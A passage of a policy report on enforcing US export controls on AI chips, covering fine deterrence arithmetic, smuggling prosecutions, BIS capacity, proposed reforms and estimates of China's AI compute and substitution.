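Suppose a reseller could sell $10 million of AI servers to a company that it knows is a front for a forbidden Chinese buyer. At a 20% profit margin, it would earn $2 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, or $20 million. If BIS catches one such sale in ten, the fine costs the reseller $2 million on average, which cancels out the profit. Breaking the rule therefore pays unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. At a 50% margin, the reseller would earn $5 million and the figure rises to 25%. In general, the break-even chance is

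m ÷ f,

where m is the profit margin and f is the fine as a multiple of the sale.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* by Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives the exact sum for 2025 as $374,474. That sum still applies because the government skipped the usual inflation adjustment this year, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for sales below about $187,000, or six chips at the price in the Super Micro case. It is a strong deterrent for those sales, since a reseller that makes $6,200 on a single chip would need to expect less than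 a 2% chance of getting caught for the sale to be worthwhile.

Peters told Congress that these maximums are too low to deter violations. A bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Rep. Keith Self, 2025) would raise them to four times the value of the transaction or $1.2 million. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to *H.R. 5853* (Congress Docket, 2025). A Senate bill on the same subject, *S. 4883* (U.S. Senate, 2026), followed in June.

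The table shows the break-even chance under the current and proposed maximum fines. It also accounts for delay, because companies usually pay fines years after they earn the profit. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine paid four years later costs it about two-thirds as much as one paid immediately (1 ÷ 1.1⁴ = 0.68). The 90% margin is a guess at what a software company makes on one more copy.

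| Profit margin | Fine of twice the sale | Twice the sale, paid four years later | Four times the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 66% | 22.5% |

Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered. If every discovery led to the maximum fine, that rate would deter a reseller with a 20% margin, even after a four-year delay. But journalists made some of the discoveries, and many of the resellers are abroad, so the chance of paying a fine is lower.

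The calculation leaves out several deterrents. People who break the rule deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also take away a company's right to deal in US exports, which could close a business that sells little else. A large company also risks its reputation, and may lose suppliers who don't want to be part of the next investigation. On the other hand, BIS often settles for less than the maximum, and a shell company with no assets can disappear. The salesperson who earns a bonus on the deal may also have left by the time the company pays the fine.

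Most gatekeepers choose how carefully to check orders without ever deciding to help a smuggler. Suppose the same reseller gets 100 orders of $10 million each, and two come from front companies. A thorough check costs $10,000 per order, or $1 million in total, and detects one of the two. The reseller loses $2 million of profit on that order and avoids an expected fine of $2 million, assuming a 10% chance of being caught and a $20 million fine that applies whether or not it knew. Checking therefore leaves it $1 million worse off. The check would pay for itself only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 15%.

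### Penalties and prosecutions since 2025

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells chip-design software and hardware. One of its customers was China's National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. The university bought under an alias, Central South CAD Center (DLA Piper, 2025). Kharon puts the sales at $45.3 million. In July 2025, almost five years after the last export, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140.6 million in total, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

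A simple comparison of names would have missed the alias. Better software would not have solved the problem, though, because employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary acted knowingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports that Cadence admitted this. Cadence paid about three times the value of the sales. At a 90% profit margin, even a payment of that size would deter only a company that expected at least a 29% chance of getting caught.

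Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, knew who its customer was but misread the law. It shipped machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to subsidiaries of SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, after the US had put SMIC on the Entity List. The company thought that goods "substantially transformed" in South Korea counted as Korean. Kharon points out that tariff law has a substantial transformation test, but US export controls do not. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty* reports 56 exports or attempted exports between November 2020 and July 2022.

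Applied Materials was fined $252 million in February 2026, about three and a half years after the last of the shipments. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the $126 million value of the goods (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company. The settlement also includes two internal audits and a conditional three-year denial of export privileges (Dibble, *Export Enforcement Update*).

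Smuggling prosecutions have mostly reached smaller companies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five cases with 14 defendants. Some have pleaded guilty, but in one case a court excluded key evidence. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, gives the amounts for several of them:

- Janford Realtor, in Tampa, received $3.89 million from China and exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal.
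- Hao Global, in Texas, exported or tried to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.
- Earthmade Computer, in California, allegedly sent $300 million of servers to China through Kuala Lumpur. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the owner's arrest.

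A line-of-business check should catch an estate agent that orders hundreds of AI chips, and Hao Global's accounts should have worried any seller who looked at them. The other checks would have helped less. In a Los Angeles case, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries needed no licence at the time, so the declared destination gave no reason to stop the shipment.

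These defendants are accused of running the smuggling. The government has done much less to punish sellers who were careless. The Super Micro indictment, for example, charges neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. The closest thing to a fine for poor screening is the $1.5 million paid by Exyte, a builder of chip factories, for failing to prevent transfers to companies on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its enforcement has become far tougher. Its *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties came from Cadence. The other 52 civil cases completed in the 2025 fiscal year averaged about $250,000. The report also counts 65 criminal convictions, but these include people who sent guns and drones to Mexico. The totals show that BIS can now impose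 very large fines, but a chip reseller can learn little from them about its own chance of getting caught.

### How many inspectors BIS has

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS's enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. Kessler runs the agency and was asking for money, but the numbers support the claim.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
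|---|---|---|
| BIS's whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted overseas | 25 | 65 |

The figure for the whole 2026 budget comes from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the new staff would include 290 agents.

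BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. In these checks, officials verify a foreign buyer or what it did with the goods. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 65 per officer if there were 25 of them. At that rate, a staff of 65 could do about 4,200 checks a year. Those checks would be spread across all the goods BIS controls, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, so AI data centres would get only a share.

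More visits won't help if nobody acts on the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, a period with about 9.3 million exports, or one check for every 14,600. This ratio understates the coverage, since most exports are harmless and BIS aims its checks at risky ones. It is harder to excuse that BIS had left 99 of the checks open and had never carried out 23 of these. In 13 cases, staff had also failed to add the Chinese parties to a watch list after an unsatisfactory result.

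BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency's case system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to open each record to see whether it is overdue. BIS accepted the recommendations and plans to replace its computer systems.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Figures given by Peters support this: enforcement cost $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But revenue is a poor way to judge an enforcement agency, because an agent can raise far more from a rich company that misread the rules than from a shell company that moved chips to China and has nothing left to seize.

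### Auditors and test purchases

Private auditors could do some of BIS's work. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit firms to inspect data centres, trace shipments and review sellers' customer checks. No accreditation system exists yet. BIS could accredit more auditors without waiting for Congress to fund more officials, and auditors with local knowledge may judge a Malaysian company's records better than an officer covering several countries.

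The main weakness is that the company under inspection would probably choose and pay the auditor. An auditor with a reputation for finding smugglers may lose clients to one that finds none. Auditors can also get too close to the people they inspect. According to the Super Micro indictment, one auditor was lodging with a buyer in Southeast Asia. BIS could reduce these problems by assigning the auditors itself, repeating a random sample of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from any who missed something obvious.

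An audit of customer checks examines the seller rather than the buyer. BIS already imposes compliance audits in settlements, as it did with Applied Materials, but only after a company has broken the rules. Avellar and Grunewald would make audits of customer checks routine. Whenever a customer bought more than a set number of chips in a year, the seller would file a report from an accredited auditor or a screening service. BIS would use software to compare the reports with licences and shipping records and find customers with no report, and officials would read the high-risk files.

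This system depends on sellers to notice and report which customers have passed the threshold. A seller that wants to avoid attention can leave a customer out, or treat three related companies as separate customers. The software would catch the omission if the shipping records were accurate, but might not link the three companies to each other. A complete file doesn't prove its contents are true. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "medium", the same rating they give the customer checks it would audit.

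Test purchases like those made from DNA companies would check whether sellers screen buyers without relying on the sellers' paperwork. BIS's annual report lists warning letters, seizures and end-use checks, but no programme of test purchases. A few tests would be weak evidence about any one seller, because a company that fails to recognise one disguised buyer in five still has a 33% chance of passing five tests in a row (0.8⁵). Realistic tests also cost money, because someone posing as a buyer of $10 million of servers needs a bank account, a plausible history and perhaps a data centre to show visitors. BIS could more easily test many small resellers than a few large server makers.

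### Rewards and protection for firms and their staff

Employees often know what an inspector would take months to find out. BIS accepts tips but has no programme to pay for them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who report violations 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). For a fine the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and it was before the House in June.

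The model for rewarding informants is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits it with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. Informants get a share of what the government collects, so chip smuggling may produce fewer rewards. An engineer who reports Applied Materials could become rich, but a warehouse worker who reports a shell company might get nothing. Informants in China would also take serious personal risks. Tips take time to investigate, so receiving many of them could make matters worse at an agency that already has more leads than it can follow.

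A company can also report its own violation through BIS's voluntary disclosure procedure, and BIS normally treats companies that do so more leniently. This helps honest firms that discover a mistake, but gives firms that expect to escape detection little reason to come forward. Suppose disclosure would halve a $20 million fine. A company that sees a 10% chance of getting caught expects to lose $2 million if it keeps quiet and $10 million if it confesses. It gains by confessing only if the chance exceeds 50%. Voluntary disclosure therefore works best alongside inspections and informants, which make companies think they are more likely to be caught.

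Cooperation after an investigation begins can also reduce a penalty. Cadence received only a 20% reduction because it did not fully cooperate, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*.

A safe harbour for firms that screened in good faith would change the earlier calculation more directly. The reseller's thorough check detected one of two front companies, but the reseller still faced an expected fine of $2 million for the other. A safe harbour would remove that fine, leaving the reseller $1 million better off for checking instead of $1 million worse off. The EAR still have no general safe harbour of this kind, despite the 2004 proposal.

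Companies might buy the cheapest check that qualifies. If the reseller could get the same protection from a $500 questionnaire that detected nobody, it would have no reason to spend $10,000. A safe harbour should therefore depend partly on results, such as how often the seller recognises disguised buyers in test purchases. Regular audits could help expose firms that keep thorough records but ignore what is in them.

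### Pressure on foreign governments

None of these tools works well against a reseller whose own government won't act against it. In its November 2026 rule, BIS therefore threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. It also threatens to add the foreign companies and people involved to the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving exports.

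Measures against named companies are easier to justify than a penalty on a whole country, because they fall on whoever BIS believes took part. A country-wide penalty also harms hospitals, universities and legitimate data centres. It can still be useful because it gives the government a reason to act, and only the local police can search a warehouse in Johor. But officials will have to decide what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that ignores evidence of smuggling clearly tolerates it, though officials in Washington may struggle to distinguish that government from one that has too few investigators.

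The US government also rewards other governments for cooperating. According to BIS's annual report, several countries have committed in trade agreements to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have deals that let them invest in advanced chips under security conditions. A government with such an agreement could lose its benefits if it lets chips disappear.

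Some governments had begun to act before the rule. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. Malaysia announced in July 2025 that exporting or transshipping American AI chips would require a permit. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. These steps matter because local courts can try people whom US agents cannot arrest. Having taken them, those governments are also less likely to accept the suggestion that they have been idle.

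Singapore's first response to the November rule was cautious. Singapore and Malaysia both have reason to resent the exclusion for American buyers, but they also want to attract data centres, so they would gain little from a public quarrel with the US over smuggling.

The Commerce Department used a procedure that let the rule take effect without first giving companies a chance to comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). EconoTimes reports that Nvidia has announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board.

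The pressure could also push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, which ask fewer questions about who will use their chips. Clear criteria for leaving the list of five countries would reduce that risk. Malaysia's government would then know how many inspections or prosecutions would free its data-centre companies from the licence requirement.

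## Judging whether a control point still works

An evaluator has to look at the market as well as BIS's records to judge whether Chinese companies have less computing power than they would have had without the chip controls. BIS's counts of fines and inspections don't measure that difference.

### Six measures

An evaluator would want to know:

- how much of the market the screened suppliers cover
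- what share of violations they catch
- how many honest customers they turn away
- what each case costs
- how many refused buyers get what they want from an unscreened supplier
- whether the rule achieves its aim.

Coverage, detection and displacement can be combined. Suppose screened suppliers receive a share c of all forbidden orders and detect a share d of those, and a share s of the refused buyers find a substitute elsewhere. The share of forbidden orders that the rule really prevents is

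c × d × (1 − s).

If the rule covers 90% of forbidden orders, suppliers detect half of those, and one in five refused buyers finds a substitute, the rule prevents 36% of forbidden orders. If four in five find a substitute, it prevents 9%, even though suppliers screen just as well.

Coverage is easiest to measure for chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that US companies' chips provided 96% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. For cloud computing, Epoch AI's figure of 71% for the five largest owners measures who owns the chips but not who rents them. For model access, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* reports that one host of open models was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled in March 2026. This is only a partial measure, because most of those users were probably never refused by a closed developer.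 It shows how heavily open models are used but not how many people turned to them after being refused.

No one knows what share of violations is caught at any stage. Feldgoise tells Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of chip smuggling is hidden. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate can't be used to determine the hidden share, because it is based on an assumed discovery rate.

Wrongful refusals leave even fewer traces. A seller with doubts about a customer may drop the sale, so nobody has a list of the honest buyers who were refused. A regulator could check for these refusals by sending test orders from genuine but unfamiliar companies, such as a new Malaysian start-up, alongside the disguised ones. Developers can count the harmless requests that their classifiers block, but US rules don't require them to publish the number.

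In fiscal year 2025, BIS spent roughly $740,000 on enforcement for each completed civil case or conviction, across all the goods it controls. This excludes sellers' spending on checks, which is probably much higher.

| Measure | Chips | Rented compute | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market covered | Measurable | Ownership only | Partly, from companies' own traffic figures |
| Violations caught | Only by assuming how much is hidden | Not measured | Not measured for false accounts |
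| Wrongful refusals | Not measured | Not measured | Developers could count them |
| Cost per case | Government's share only | Not measured | Not measured |
| Displacement | Measurable from Chinese chip shipments | Not measured | Partly |
| Effect on the aim | Estimates of Chinese compute | Too early, since the rule dates from November 2026 | Indirectly, from the lead of closed models over open ones |

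Better detection tools would not fill all the gaps for rented compute. Power meters can show that a data centre is running a heavy workload, but Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing would be mistaken for AI training from their readings.

### How much compute Chinese companies have

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says the chip controls aim to keep the US lead in advanced chips and related AI, and to slow China's progress. Nobody outside the two governments can measure their effect on China's armed forces, so evaluators mostly look at compute.

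| Estimate | What it counts | Chinese share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Domestic, imported and smuggled chips, plus compute rented abroad | About an eighth |

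Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the first estimate and adds that the Chinese share has been falling. The second, also by Epoch AI, is from October 2026 and puts the US share at 72%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the widest count, 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so by these figures one American developer had more than half as much compute as all of China.

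Yet China has enough computing power for a few large projects. One percent of ChinaTalk's total is 28,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half months at 40% utilisation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that this is why Chinese companies can still train competitive models. The shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can offer them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which is consistent with that account. However, Chinese firms charge less, so the revenue gap exaggerates the difference in use.

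### Whether the controls bind or speed up substitution

The first argument that the controls still constrain China is based on chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

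High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of its 2026 chips will use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the US restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

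It is harder to say how much compute China would have had without the controls. The think tank IFP estimated that if the US allowed no chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the US would gain 31 times as much AI compute that year as China. Selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, would reduce that advantage to less than 4 times. IFP was arguing against the sales, and its first scenario is unrealistic because smuggling continues, but the size of the difference suggests the restriction matters.

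The opposite reading is based on who supplies China. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. By 2025 it had 55% and Chinese makers had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), relaying Reuters' account of IDC data, gives Nvidia 34% and Huawei 28% for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 fewer cards than a year earlier, while shipments of a category made up almost entirely of Chinese chips rose by about 450,000, so substitutes filled most of the gap in number of cards. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year.

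CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls pushed Chinese chip users towards domestic suppliers, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed to do. These users had preferred foreign products because they were better, but the controls created a risk of being cut off. Chinese-made equipment rose from 25% to 35% of the country's chip-tool market between 2024 and 2025, above the government's 30% target. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that expensive compute pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models.

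Both readings can be true, because domestic chips can gain market share while the total supply of compute shrinks. If a country buys 60 foreign chips and 40 domestic ones, and the foreign supply falls to 5, the domestic share rises to 89% even if domestic production stays the same. Chinese production is growing, but Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. So far the controls have limited China's compute, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win.

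Those customers could matter more later. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel" in which AI developers who have to use Huawei's chips find the faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips attract more developers. This process has made little progress so far. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

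Substitution has already weakened the US government's bargaining position. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) points out that when US officials approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, Chinese authorities blocked the purchases. The licence conditions on screening remote users have no effect if the companies cannot buy the chips.

### Less compute for the same ability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold in about 15 months. The table applies the same rate to a customer who rents 760 H100s, the most that BIS's November rule allows without a licence.

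| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3½ months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some models at the frontier therefore fall outside California's legal definition of a frontier model.

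The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. A reply notes that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold. In that case the threshold still works for the very top models, but not for the ones just behind them.

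A sixfold average may also overstate what a small operator gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's made-up example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If many methods work like this, the later rows of the table understate the threshold's effectiveness.

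More efficient training methods weaken safety thresholds more than chip controls. A fixed threshold meant to catch models that could help make a weapon will eventually miss them, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train them. Chip controls meant to keep a lead over China are less affected, because better methods help both sides and the side with more chips can use them on a larger scale.

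OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set limits based on pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Cloud providers also couldn't use the limit for screening, because they can count a customer's chips but can't see the model's loss.

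### Training spread over many sites

Rules on large computing clusters assume that a large training run needs such a cluster. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who divides the work among many small sites, each below the strictest proposed registration threshold, connected by ordinary internet lines. Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute. The hardware would cost about $31 million to exceed the EU's threshold and $3.8 billion to exceed California's.

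Those prices are a deterrent, since dispersed training at the EU's threshold costs about three times as much as training at one site. A dispersed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would also produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient single-site run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simulated runs are far larger than any that have been demonstrated. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold.

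Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
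| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

A dispersed operation needs more chips and staff than a single data centre, so there are more chips for a registry to find and more people who could report the operation. Reports from informants require no new hardware, whereas location checks would miss many chips already in use. A memory threshold would make exceeding the EU's limit roughly 50% more expensive, but it would not prevent evasion. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because, although they could hinder private groups, governments would have to slow everybody's connection.

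These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that a training threshold shouldn't be used alone. Dispersed training weakens screening at the chip sale less than it weakens a training threshold, because the developer must still obtain the chips and needs more of them.

### Computing that a training threshold misses

A developer can also get more ability out of a finished model by using more compute each time it answers. The model might try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt, or reason at length before replying. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once takes only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute per answer. The EU's AI Act, the former US reporting order and Britain's voluntary code all set their thresholds by training compute and set no requirements for the compute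 used to answer. BIS's capacity threshold for rented chips avoids part of this problem, but it covers only customers with owners in China and other restricted countries.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen use technology that major providers already operate, such as request logs and account limits. Calling these fifteen ready assumes that the provider is honest and the user has only modest skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who retrains an open model can remove the controls built into it.

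Regulators also lack basic data on how developers divide their compute between training models and running them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If other developers did the same, a regulator could see how much compute a training threshold leaves out, although it would have to trust the companies' figures.

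### How long a closed model stays ahead

Screening a model's users works for as long as they can't download an equally good model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to reach the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

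Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A regulator should probably trust the private tests more, because developers can't prepare for them. Either way, a programme that gives security teams early access to a powerful model has only months before others can download a similar one.

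Screening at one stage can affect this gap at another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future open models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. If the controls keep Chinese developers a few months further behind, they give American developers more time to screen their users. Nobody has measured how many of the 93 days the controls account for.

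### What keeps the control points in place

Chipmaking remains extremely concentrated. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that US rules stop Chinese designers from making advanced AI chips at foreign factories such as TSMC's, so they depend on less advanced factories at home. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and expects that ratio to last until 2030. More memory won't solve this, because as Chinese memory production grows, Huawei's output will be limited less by scarce memory and more by slow chips.

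Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China has 18 times its 2026 capacity for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia would still make several times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

This forecast depends on China not mass-producing extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. CSIS cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built one, partly from old ASML components. Turning a working prototype into enough reliable machines to fill a factory would take much more work, but success would undermine the controls more than any of the smuggling cases.

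Demand for compute also helps keep the controls relevant. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls behind even as its models become more efficient. Kaplan reports that many Claude models needed little compute, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it for experiments and serving customers as well as for the final training run.

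The present concentration gives governments a limited time to build stronger checks into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that meters that securely count a chip's operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Huawei's main hope of getting around SMIC's limits is to stack layers of logic, and it plans its first AI chip built this way for 2030.
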